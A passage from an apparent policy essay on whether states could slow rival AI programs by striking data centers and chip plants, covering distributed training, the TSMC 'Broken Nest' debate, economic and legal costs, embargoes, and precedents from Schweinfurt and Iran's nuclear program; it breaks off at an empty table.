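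Kenny Huang, who chairs Taiwan's internet registry, nevertheless expects AI facilities to move underground. In CircleID's *The Kinetic Frontier*, he sees early signs of "bunkerization" but names no AI site that has moved. The UAE was considering building underground after the strikes, and it has more reason than most to accept the delay.

### Spreading a training run over several sites

Dispersal is faster because it can use buildings that already exist. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to make it a priority. Companies already serve customers from many places, but training a single model is harder to divide because the chips must keep the model's internal numbers synchronized.

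In ordinary training, each chip works on a different batch of data and calculates how the model should change. The chips then combine their results and update the model together before starting on the next batch. Every chip waits for the slowest, and one failure can stall them all. When the chips are far apart, moving the data needed for each update also becomes difficult.

A family of training methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication) relaxes this requirement. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model alone for a fixed number of steps. The groups then average the changes to their copies and use the average to update the shared model. If they do this every 100 steps, they exchange about a hundredth as much data.

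*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a training method that removes the remaining wait. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, once a minimum number have reported, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group that drops out picks up the current model when it returns. The team simulated very large clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. The table shows the share of the cluster's time spent on useful work.

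| Separate groups | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 4 | 96% | 89% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 96% | 86% |

The resulting models performed about as well as ordinarily trained ones. However, the team ran its real experiments on thousands of chips and scaled them to mimic larger clusters. It also modeled scattered breakdowns after which the chips return to service. A destroyed site would not return, but a run split evenly over 16 sites would lose about 6 percent of its original chips with each site destroyed and could continue on the rest.

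Long-distance links have also become practical. AIgazine reports that Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, at more than 96 percent of normal speed. The figure comes from Nvidia, which sells the equipment for such links, so it is probably close to the best case. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research in which DiLoCo methods beat ordinary training in certain settings and worked better as models grew.

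Leading companies have trained models across multiple sites for some time. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google DeepMind used several data centers to train its first Gemini model, though the number of data centers and the distances between them are not public. OpenAI has said it did the same for GPT-4.5. Transformer also quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, saying that Microsoft alone had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. That is less than a twentieth of what Amazon planned to spend on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026.

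These companies spread out their data centers to find electricity, which may not protect them much. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would draw about 830 megawatts, nearly as much as the average of today's five largest sites. An attacker could find all twelve but would have to hit most of them. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they adopt such a design.

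Spreading a training run over thousands of small computers would hide it better but would suit a frontier program poorly. A separate Epoch AI analysis finds that training over the public internet could work at frontier scale and that such projects are growing about twentyfold a year, but that they are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade. This forecast applies less to a government program, because a state could requisition chips rather than wait for volunteers.

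### Why chip plants are harder to bury or divide

A data center consists largely of identical racks, so its owner can move half of them to another town and have two working data centers. A chip plant is closer to a single production line. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps and returns to the same kinds of machine many times, so a plant split between two buildings would produce nothing unless each building had a complete set of machines.

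Fabs are also too large for the underground space that exists. The clean rooms in the first three phases of TSMC's Fab 18 cover about 160,000 square meters, more than the whole floor area that the Lefdal mine's operator advertises. Clean-room air must stay almost free of dust, and the floors almost free of vibration. One of ASML's EUV machines weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in some 40 freight containers and takes months to install. A company could not quietly move a leading-edge fab in a crisis.

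A fab also needs a large workforce and constant deliveries. Intel's plant at Kiryat Gat in southern Israel employs more than 4,000 people, according to CTech. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Israel factory expansion cancellation rumors unfounded according to official statements* (2024) reported that plans to expand the plant came with a new $900 million power plant, supported by an agreement with Intel. Taiwan's chip industry depends on a wide range of chemicals, components and machinery. In March 2026, analysts and executives warned that the Iran war, thousands of kilometers away, could choke off some of these supplies and raise the island's electricity costs, according to Bloomberg's *Iran War Chokepoints Begin to Cast Doubt on Global Chip Supply* (2026). A concrete roof over a fab does not protect it from supply shortages or higher electricity costs.

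HBM plants have the same difficulties, since HBM makers also need full-scale wafer fabs. Packaging is a partial exception because it can go into existing buildings, as TSMC's expansion showed. A government that wanted to disperse one stage of chip production could start there, but the packaging plants would still depend on wafers and memory from fabs it could not disperse.

### Building elsewhere or defending the site

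Governments have mostly responded by paying companies to build plants in other countries. At an event in April 2024, published in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order* (2024), Intel's then chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said that making chips cost 30 to 40 percent more in the United States than in Asia, and that American subsidies were meant to close this gap. Intel was to receive $8.5 billion in grants and more than $25 billion in tax credits. Gelsinger expected announced projects to raise the American share of world chipmaking from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent by the end of the decade. He had an interest in the subsidies, but new plants take years to build, which makes an end-of-decade target believable. New plants in Arizona reduce the losses that chip buyers would suffer from an attack on Taiwan, but they don't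 protect the plants there.

Israel has kept its fabs in place and defended the country around them. Intel's fab at Kiryat Gat is about 40 kilometers from Gaza. When the war with Hamas began in October 2023, Intel said its teams had kept operations running, Latin Times reported. By December, about 17 percent of Intel's 20,000 employees and contractors in Israel were on reserve duty, according to Axios' *Israel grants Intel $3.2 billion for $25 billion chip plant* (2023). Intel's CEO, Pat Gelsinger, said in April 2024 that in fifty years the Israeli operation had "never missed a wafer deliverable". Another Israeli chipmaker, Tower Semiconductor, reported normal production during the Iran war of 2026. The authorities had classed its plant as an essential operation, according to SemiMedia's *Tower Semiconductor says Israel fabs running normally amid security situation* (2026).

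In October 2026, an accident closed Intel's Kiryat Gat plant for two weeks, which no missile had done. The neck of a gas cylinder exploded while workers were unloading it from a truck, killing two people. Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026) calls this the worst documented damage at any Intel factory and notes that the company had feared a hit from Iran or Gaza. Intel expected the closure to cost about $300 million in the fourth quarter. NEWSru.co.il's *Intel возобновил работы по строительству нового завода в Кирьят-Гате* (2026) gives a later estimate of about $600 million in lost revenue over two quarters.

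The record therefore covers three years of nearby war without serious damage from an attack. This is good evidence that a fab can keep its staff, suppliers and customers during such a war, but weaker evidence about a determined attack on the plant itself, because no public source establishes that Iran or Hamas ever made one. A fab in Taiwan would also face a much stronger opponent.

Investment at Kiryat Gat also continued during the war. In December 2023, Israel confirmed a $3.2 billion grant for a second fab there, about 12.8 percent of the fab's $25 billion cost. Intel's business problems then delayed parts of the work, and the state withdrew a payment of 1.3 billion shekels due in 2025. Based on drone footage, SemiAnalysis judges that the first half of the building is nearly ready for machines. It expects the first chips in late 2028 and 25,000 wafers a month by early 2030.

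### Would a strike drive the survivors underground?

Iran put one of its uranium enrichment plants inside a mountain, and critics of sabotage expect AI programs to do something similar once someone attacks them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask whether repeated sabotage is viable. Each side would strengthen its defenses and use up its existing sabotage methods, so there might eventually be none left that work.

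The expectation is realistic for a small AI program. A cluster of 16,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 14 megawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency, a small fraction of what the Lefdal mine could supply. By Scher and colleagues' figures, such a cluster could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days if the work divided perfectly among its chips. That is more than 40 times what training DeepSeek-V3 took, and better algorithms would achieve more with the same number of operations each year. Acquiring the chips in secret also looks feasible, since smugglers seem to have brought hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents into China.

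A hidden program on the scale of today's leading AI companies is much less plausible. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would need well over a gigawatt of power. No known underground site comes close to that capacity, and building one would take most of a decade. The leading companies also pay for their compute partly by selling access to their models, so a company that went into hiding would need government funding to replace that revenue. In the first few years after a strike, a surviving company would more likely spread its chips among ordinary data centers, including those still under construction. It would lose some efficiency but keep most of its compute.

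Chip plants could do neither in that time. A leading-edge fab takes two to three and a half years to build above ground. If building underground multiplied that time by the same factor of three to five, it would take at least six years. Nobody has tested whether the factor applies to fabs. The owner's realistic choices are to repair the plant under better air defense, build in a safer country, or stockpile finished chips and components before an attack.

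Digging on this scale would also give rivals years of warning. A state that saw another burying its data centers might strike before the work was complete. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could avoid this by agreeing in advance on measures such as an international ban on putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines. The ban would make each side more confident that the other was not developing AI in secret or beyond reach. They add that early tracking of all AI chips would make a secret data center much less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar agreement, but their aim is to keep the threat of sabotage credible.

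A ban on bunkers would be easiest to agree on now, while almost nobody has a large one to give up. But it would leave data centers more exposed to states outside the agreement, and after the Gulf strikes the UAE could reasonably refuse to sign. The ban would have to apply only above a certain size, or it would cover archives in Svalbard and Norway's supercomputer. A program could still legally spread its chips over a hundred surface buildings, and only chip tracking would reveal where they had gone.

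## Proposals to destroy Taiwan's chip plants

Since 2021, American scholars, officials and politicians have publicly debated whether to destroy TSMC's plants if China invades Taiwan, before China can capture them. Supporters wanted to deter the invasion or deny China the plants, not to slow anyone's AI program. This is the only public debate about destroying leading-edge chip plants, and most of the objections also apply to a strike meant to stop AI development.

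### The "broken nest"

The debate began with *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. McKinney teaches strategy at Air University, an American military college, and Harris is a political scientist at Colorado State University. They think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China aimed to finish an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. If that is roughly right, they argue, a threat to defeat the invasion will not deter it, so Taiwan and the United States should threaten to make conquest do China more harm than good.

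McKinney and Harris consider TSMC's plants the best means of doing this. In 2020 Chinese factories made only 6 percent of the chips China used. If TSMC stopped, China's high-tech industries would stall in the middle of a war, and the damage would last for years afterward. They expect the prospect to worry the Communist Party, which bases its claim to rule partly on economic growth.

Beijing might doubt that Taiwan would wreck its own most valuable industry. To make the threat believable, the paper "Broken Nest" suggests a mechanism that would destroy the plants automatically once an invasion began, and American plans to evacuate Taiwan's chip engineers and give them refuge. It also suggests that Taiwan announce plans to fire missiles at chip plants on the mainland, including SMIC's in Shanghai. It cites Sweden as a precedent. During the Second World War, Sweden threatened to destroy the iron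 ore mines that supplied German industry. The precedent is weak because Sweden also kept selling Germany the ore, which gave Germany another reason not to invade.

In McKinney and Harris's version of the plan, Taiwan would destroy its own plants. They admit that the plan would have a great economic cost, but argue that a war between the United States and China would cost far more. Their plan also requires the United States to reassure China that it does not support Taiwanese independence, and to avoid anything that China's leaders would interpret as an act of war.

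Fortune (2023) called the article the War College's most-downloaded paper of the previous two years. Several American politicians and former officials then went further and suggested that the United States might destroy the plants itself. In March 2023 Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands, according to Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023). O'Brien compared the idea to Britain's decision in 1940 to sink the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany. That attack killed almost 1,300 sailors from a country that had been Britain's ally weeks before.

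Elbridge Colby, whom Trump later nominated to run policy at the Pentagon, wrote in 2023 that it would be "insane" to let China take TSMC intact. When others said the choice belonged to Taiwan, he replied that it was "not just a Taiwanese decision", Data Center Dynamics reported. In May 2023 Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, raised the idea of warning China that "we're going to blow up TSMC" if it invaded. None of these remarks was official policy, and no American government has announced a plan to destroy the plants.

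### Taiwan's objections

Taiwan's government rejected the idea each time. In October 2022 its intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, denied a report that the White House had a contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants, according to Taiwan News. Chen argued that destroying the plants was unnecessary because they could not keep making advanced chips without foreign equipment and materials. The Asia Business Daily's *If China Invades Taiwan, the US May Destroy TSMC Factories* reported that the government called the idea "unrealistic" after O'Brien's remarks. Asked about Moulton's remark, Defense Minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility.

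Hioe (2023), a Taiwanese magazine editor, wrote that an American attack on TSMC would be an act of war and that Taiwan's military would resist it. Hioe also warned that the idea would help Taiwan's opposition parties and Chinese disinformation, and criticized Moulton for ignoring what the Taiwanese might do. Any state planning to strike plants in Taiwan, for whatever purpose, should expect Taiwan's armed forces to defend them.

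Taiwan would also need the plants in a war. In reply to McKinney and Harris, The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that Taiwan's missiles need advanced chips, so destroying TSMC would weaken the defense the plan was supposed to support.

### Is the threat needed?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* makes the fullest case against these proposals. It argues that China wanted Taiwan long before Taiwan made chips, and would want it as much if the island were poor and agrarian. A Chinese government that decided to invade would already have accepted enormous economic losses, so a ruined chip industry would not stop it. The threat also helps China persuade the Taiwanese that the United States sees them as pawns. In February 2023 Chinese state media began to discuss an alleged American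 "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and China's foreign minister repeated the phrase a month later.

The Council's main argument is that China could not keep the plants running without foreign support. TSMC's fabs need continual service, parts and software from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and from their counterparts in allied countries. If the American and allied governments cut off this support, the fabs would fall behind and eventually stop, even if no one attacked them.

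This argument seems right about TSMC's long-term output, and it means that China already faces most of the punishment that McKinney and Harris want to threaten. It is less convincing about what China could learn. SMIC has no EUV lithography machines, and a captured fab would give Chinese engineers many to take apart. China might also capture some of the people who knew how to run them.

It may be possible to stop the EUV machines without destroying them. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable them if China invaded. According to the South China Morning Post's version of the story, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could do so remotely, and the Dutch government had run simulations of an invasion. The story relied on unnamed sources, and both companies declined to comment. It is not public how long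 a shutdown would last or whether China could reverse it.

Disabling only the EUV machines would harm fewer people than destroying fabs. No one would die, and other production lines could still make chips that do not need these machines, including most car chips. But phones and computers, like AI, would lose their supply of processors. An outside power would also need the consent of either a Dutch company and its government or TSMC itself.

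### What the world would lose

Most estimates of the economic damage cover a war or a blockade, which would stop much else besides Taiwan's chip supply. Bloomberg Economics (2026) modeled both in February and put the first-year cost of a US-China war over Taiwan at $10.6 trillion. An estimate from Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, covers a blockade. The scenario closest to a strike on chip plants alone, an end to chip supplies from Taiwan, appears in a confidential report that the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned in 2022. *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a *New York Times* investigation by Mickle, revealed the report's figures for that scenario.

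| Source | Event | World output | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | War | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% | −40% |
| Bloomberg Economics | Year-long blockade | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% | −12.5% |
| Vision of Humanity | Blockade | −2.8% | not given | −7% | nearly −40% |
| 2022 industry report | Loss of Taiwan's chips | not given | −11% | −16% | not given |

The industry report gives the largest loss estimates for both the United States and China, although it considers only chips. The Biden administration was seeking subsidies for American fabs when it encouraged the association to study the problem, and the association's members stood to receive those subsidies. That is a reason for caution, but even without it, Bloomberg Economics' blockade figure of about $5.9 trillion would probably be the better guide because its method is published. Lost chips account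 for most of that figure, and tariffs and falling markets account for the rest.

Bloomberg Economics assumes that makers of phones, cars and machinery cut output in proportion to the chips they lose. Companies would save scarce chips for their most valuable products, which would reduce the loss. But a single missing chip can stop a whole production line. If production stopped in every industry that depends on chips, Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost more than 15 percent of world output. It expects chip inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade, while the industry report estimated that those of many large American technology companies would last several months.

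By June 2026, Bloomberg Economics had put the worldwide loss from a war at a little over 8 percent. Leonard (2026), in *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem*, reports that Germany's economy would shrink by about 14 percent, roughly twice the percentage decline in America or China. Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026) reports that Raymond Greene, who heads the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, warned in September that a conflict could cost more than the Second World War. Greene was speaking about a war, not the loss of chips.

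A strike on the plants could cost less than a blockade in the first year, because Taiwan's shipping would continue, but the losses would last longer. Plants that survive a blockade can restart within months, while badly damaged ones could take two years or more to reopen.

The losses would reach far beyond AI. According to Bloomberg Economics, losing access to Taiwan would remove 62 percent of the world's most advanced processors and 31 percent of less advanced chips. In a war, Apple could lose more than 90 percent of its iPhone sales, and worldwide smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80 percent. The PC market would suffer less because Intel makes many of its own processors. Taiwan supplies about 18 percent of the chips that carmakers use, which puts up to 1.9 million vehicles from the three big German manufacturers at risk in 2026. Mickle reports that tractors and cellphone towers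 would also be affected. Leonard reports that pacemakers and insulin pumps would run short, so some patients could die.

AI's share of production gives a rough measure of how indiscriminate such a strike would be. The biggest AI chip designers used only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers in 2025, so a strike that destroyed a typical slice of that production would have taken about seven wafers from phones, computers and other products for every wafer taken from AI. The ratio has fallen as AI's share has grown. Strikes on HBM and packaging plants, which produce almost entirely for AI, would do less harm to the supply of other goods. They could still reduce the supply of ordinary memory for phones and computers, because Samsung and SK Hynix make that as well as HBM.

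A country that attacked Taiwan's chip plants would not decide which other countries lost their supply. Leonard describes a European exercise in which Taiwan's chip exports fell by half. The European officials thought their economies would cope, until representatives of Taipei and Washington told them that the United States would get all the remaining chips because Taiwan relies on American military support. Destroying half of Taiwan's output to slow the American AI program might therefore leave American AI companies with most of their supply and European factories with none.

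### Workers and neighbors

TSMC had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024, most of them in Taiwan. Leading-edge fabs run day and night, so they are never empty. Many of the company's plants are in Hsinchu, a city of about 450,000 people, and others are near the larger cities of Taichung and Tainan. Bloomberg Economics notes that Taiwan is so densely built that many military targets are close to economic centers.

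Fabs also store toxic and flammable chemicals that could endanger people nearby if released. In 2012, hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use in large quantities, leaked from a small chemical plant in Gumi, South Korea. It killed five workers, and thousands of residents sought medical treatment. Modern fabs have much better safety systems than that plant had, but they were not designed to withstand bombing.

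The McKinney and Harris proposal is more humane than a foreign attack in one way: Taiwan could empty its plants before destroying them. A foreign attacker could also give warning, since a fab cannot be moved. The law of war requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. But a warning would also give the host time to bring in air defenses and ask its allies for help, so an attacker would be tempted to strike without one. Chip workers and their neighbors would be in far greater danger than the staff of a data center, and the losses abroad would be far larger than those from the interrupted banking and deliveries in the Gulf.

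### A strike meant to stop an AI program

The United States would have little reason to destroy TSMC's plants in order to stop a Chinese AI program, as long as Taiwan governed itself. The American AI program depends on the plants much more than China's does, and Taiwan already cooperates with American export controls. This would change only if China were about to capture the plants, which is the situation Colby had in mind.

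China has more reason to consider destroying the plants, since they supply almost all of the American program's new chips. But in every estimate that covers both countries, China's economy loses more than America's, and China's AI companies would lose most of their own new compute too. To attack the plants, a Chinese government would have to fear American AI more than it feared losing about a tenth of its economy. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to be that afraid, but a state that afraid would probably also want to destroy the American chips already installed.

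States enforcing an AI treaty might also consider striking a country that made chips outside the treaty's controls. Of these cases, this is the only one where the country hosting the plants could itself be the violator.

### The law where the host has done nothing wrong

A state that hosts chip plants and lets its companies sell to lawful customers has not attacked anyone, and the UN Charter's ban on force protects it. A government that feared an American or Chinese AI program could not claim self-defense if it struck that program's suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan.

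Even during a war between the two AI powers, the law of neutrality would protect a country that hosts chip plants and stays out of the war. The fifth Hague Convention of 1907 makes neutral territory inviolable and allows a neutral state's private companies to export arms to either side, so they may export processors too. The host would lose this protection if it joined the war, and if it let one side fight from its territory, the other could claim a right to act there, but exporting chips does not amount to either.

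An attacker might argue that it acted out of necessity, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone, including the host country. The International Law Commission, which drafts rules for the United Nations, accepts necessity as an excuse in narrow circumstances. But its 2001 articles on state responsibility rule out that excuse for breaches of the most basic norms, which the commission says include the ban on aggression. MIRI's draft treaty would also provide no grounds for attacking a host that let inspectors track its chips.

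Taiwan's status complicates this, since most governments do not recognize it as a state and China would call its own strike there an internal matter. Many international lawyers hold that the ban on force also protects territories that have long governed themselves. A 1970 UN General Assembly declaration supports that view, saying that states must not use force to violate armistice lines and other international lines of demarcation. Because Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, it could also treat an American attack on TSMC as an attack on China.

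### Allies and nuclear weapons

Bombing a data center in Tennessee would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state on its own soil. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have no nuclear weapons and are much closer to China, so a Chinese leader might regard their chip plants as the safer target. But the United States supports all three, to different degrees.

The United States has defense treaties with South Korea, from 1953, and Japan, from 1960 in its present form. In each, the United States says that, following its own constitutional procedures, it would "act to meet the common danger" if someone attacked its partner. Neither treaty specifies military action, but the United States has tens of thousands of troops in each country and has extended its nuclear deterrent to both. Pyeongtaek, South Korea, has a large Samsung chip campus and the biggest American military base overseas, so an attack there could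 kill American soldiers.

The United States ended its defense treaty with Taiwan when it recognized Beijing. The weaker Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 replaced the treaty and does not commit the United States to fight. It does commit the United States to supply defensive arms and to maintain the ability to resist force that would endanger Taiwan's security or its "social or economic system", a phrase that plainly covers the chip industry. It also requires the president to inform Congress of such a threat and decide with Congress how to respond.

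Successive US presidents have followed a policy of strategic ambiguity, leaving China unsure whether they would defend Taiwan. Trump publicly returned to this policy after questioning in 2024 why the United States should defend Taiwan without payment. Leonard reports that the war with Iran has depleted American weapons stocks, and quotes Jennifer Welch of Bloomberg Economics saying that deterrence "may be at its weakest point in years". China may therefore expect an attack in Taiwan to carry less risk than one in South Korea or Japan.

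The attack would still be risky for China. Even on Taiwanese soil, an attack intended to cripple American AI would be an attack on American interests, and it would damage the American economy too, so Washington might respond even if it would not have fought for Taiwan alone. Taiwan could also retaliate by itself, perhaps against the mainland chip plants that McKinney and Harris wanted it to threaten. Bloomberg Economics assumes in its war scenario that neither the United States nor China strikes the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons, but warns that a real war would carry a serious risk of both.

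### Cutting off the chips without force

An embargo can deny a program new chips without destroying the plants. It can also be selective, so a company banned from selling AI chips to one country can keep supplying chips for phones and cars worldwide. The government that imposes an embargo can lift it the next day.

Huawei's case shows that export controls can cut off a chip buyer, though not completely. In 2020 the United States barred chipmakers anywhere in the world from using American technology to make chips for Huawei without a license. TSMC complied, and Huawei lost its main supplier without any loss of life or damage to a plant. Huawei still got TSMC dies through a proxy. Destroying the fabs would have prevented that, but it would also have ended production of every other chip made there.

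An embargo works only if the countries that make chips and chip-making equipment cooperate. In November 2026, Congress was considering the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allies' rules on equipment for China into line with American ones. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt comparable controls, after which the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies' equipment. The Dutch government told parliament that it "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an interest in such disputes, but Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) describes the same objection.

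The bill would cover more than ASML's most advanced machines. Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, reports that it would also restrict the sale and servicing of an older generation of lithography equipment that China already uses. Without servicing, those machines would gradually become less reliable, so the bill could reduce output at existing Chinese plants as well as block new ones. If the bill passes, the Dutch government intends to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU. The 150 days would also give Chinese chipmakers time to stock up on machines and parts, as Chinese companies did with HBM.

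Governments enforcing an embargo must also know where the equipment is. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China, which would break the export rules. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Individual chips will be even harder to track than a 180-tonne machine.

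These weaknesses are serious, but the United States can strengthen, repeat or reverse an embargo. Tightening export rules would also harm its allies much less than an attack on their factories would. An embargo is clearly the better way to slow the Chinese program's access to foreign chips.

China has no equivalent way to slow the American program. It cannot persuade Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to stop supplying the United States, on which Taiwan and South Korea depend for their defense. It can restrict exports of critical minerals, as it did in 2025. Such restrictions would slow chip production somewhat, but they would affect every buyer of chips and encourage other countries to find new mineral suppliers.

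A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would come closer. Beijing might present it as a customs inspection, but the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes blockading another state's ports. Bloomberg Economics considers a full blockade unlikely because it could lead to war and would not guarantee China control of the island. A blockade would leave the fabs intact, and chip exports could resume within months after it ended.

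## Ball bearings and centrifuges: two campaigns against production

States have bombed industries to slow a rival's arms production or nuclear program, but none has done so to slow an AI program. In 1943, American bombers attacked the factories that made about half of Germany's ball bearings, hoping that the loss of one component would cripple German arms production. In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked almost every stage of Iran's nuclear program, including its working centrifuges and the workshops that made new ones. The German campaign targeted only the flow of new bearings, while the Iranian one targeted both the stock of centrifuges and the flow of new ones.

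### Schweinfurt

Ball bearings let wheels, shafts and gun turrets turn with little friction, so aircraft, tanks and most factory machines need them. In 1943, plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government body of civilian and military experts, studied the industry's records and questioned German officials. Air University's *Strategic Bombing Surveys* reprints the Survey's summary report of September 1945.

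On August 17, 1943, the Americans lost 36 of the 200 bombers that attacked Schweinfurt. That raid and one on Regensburg the same day killed about 200 civilians. In September, Schweinfurt's bearing output was 35 percent of its pre-raid level. On October 14, the Americans sent 228 bombers, lost 62 and had another 138 damaged. They could not sustain losses on that scale, and they did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

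Germany still had about two-thirds of its usual bearing supply in September, assuming its other plants kept up their output. Arms makers covered part of the gap from large stocks of bearings, and engineers redesigned equipment to use other types. The government gave one official unlimited priority in obtaining workers and materials and began dispersing the industry. Repairs went quickly because the bombs had damaged machine tools much less than buildings. Despite further raids, production had returned to its earlier level by autumn 1944.

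The survey found no evidence that the raids had "any measurable effect on essential war production". The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who worked on the survey, says the same in a recollection in American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024). The finding is strong because it draws on Germany's own records. It is less informative about what a longer campaign would have done, since the Allies dropped only about half of one percent of their total bomb tonnage on the bearing plants. Albert Speer, who ran German arms production, later claimed that repeated attacks on all the bearing plants at once would have brought arms production to a standstill within four months, but nobody can check this.

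German aircraft factories recovered in much the same way. In late February 1944 and the following weeks, the Americans hit every known aircraft plant in Germany, yet the German air force accepted more planes in March than in January. The industry had spare capacity, and a special staff split production into small units that were hard to attack.

The campaign against synthetic oil plants went very differently. Thirteen plants made nearly all of Germany's aviation fuel, and they were too large and complex to disperse easily. Their monthly fuel output fell from 316,000 tons before the attacks to 17,000 tons in September 1944. As many as 350,000 people worked on repairs and often restarted a plant within days, but the Allies then bombed it again. It took 22 attacks over a year to hold the largest plant, Leuna, to an average of 9 percent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

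Chip plants resemble the oil plants more than the bearing factories, because a company cannot easily divide a fab among small buildings. The attacks on Leuna therefore suggest that an attacker could keep a fab shut, but only by striking it again whenever it restarted. Striking fabs could also cause wider harm, as striking the oil plants did. Those plants made much of Germany's nitrogen, so farmers lost fertilizer when the army lost fuel. Agriculture received 54 percent of the nitrogen supply in the 1943–44 crop year, and the government later cut its allocation for the next year to nothing.

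### Iran's centrifuges and workshops

A nuclear weapon usually needs uranium that is about 90 percent uranium-235, an isotope that is rare in nature. Iran converted natural uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, at Isfahan. Centrifuges, which spin the gas at very high speed, then raised the share of uranium-235 at two plants at Natanz and one at Fordow. Workshops in Karaj and Tehran made centrifuge parts. Iran said its program was peaceful. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program.

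Israel began its attacks on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 21. The table combines the damage listed in *Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, from the Washington nonprofit Arms Control Association, with a later survey of satellite images by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. David Albright, a former UN inspector, runs the Institute for Science and International Security, which published the survey.

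| Part of the program | Role | Damage in June 2025 | Condition in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Installed capacity | Severe at all three | No significant enrichment |
| Centrifuge workshops in Karaj and Tehran | New capacity | Two Karaj workshops in ruins, Tehran center hit | Karaj still in ruins; few or no new centrifuges |
| Conversion plant at Isfahan | Supply of gas to the centrifuges | Severe | Still in ruins |
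| Enriched uranium | Past output | Probably little | Amount and location unverified |

The strikes disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to the institute's figures in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Iran may have kept others in storage. Iran Watch's *Nuclear Strikes on Iran* suggests that Iran moved equipment out of some sites before the attacks and might have enough centrifuges left for a small plant.

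Earlier attacks on the workshops alone had achieved much less. Albright and colleagues attribute an explosion at a centrifuge assembly center at Natanz in July 2020 to Israeli sabotage, and a drone damaged the Karaj workshop in June 2021. Iran moved some of the work to Isfahan, repaired Karaj and resumed making parts there. Meanwhile, the centrifuges it had already installed kept enriching uranium. By June 2025 it had enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs, if it enriched the material further.

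Without the conversion plant at Isfahan, Iran could not make new gas for its centrifuges, so the uranium it had already converted became more important, as bdnews24 (2025) pointed out. Iran also needs a way to turn enriched gas into metal before it can build a bomb. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the loss of that capability made the location of the stockpile irrelevant. His argument is doubtful, because the metal step handles far less material than an enrichment plant does, and Iran could probably replace it on a smaller scale.

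### How long was the delay?

Official estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to many years. Davenport's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025), an article for the Arms Control Association, collects most of them. The Pentagon's figure also appears in the Washington Examiner's *Iran nuclear program set back one to two years*. The last two rows of the table come from *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and from a Reuters report in Arab News, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

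| Source | Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
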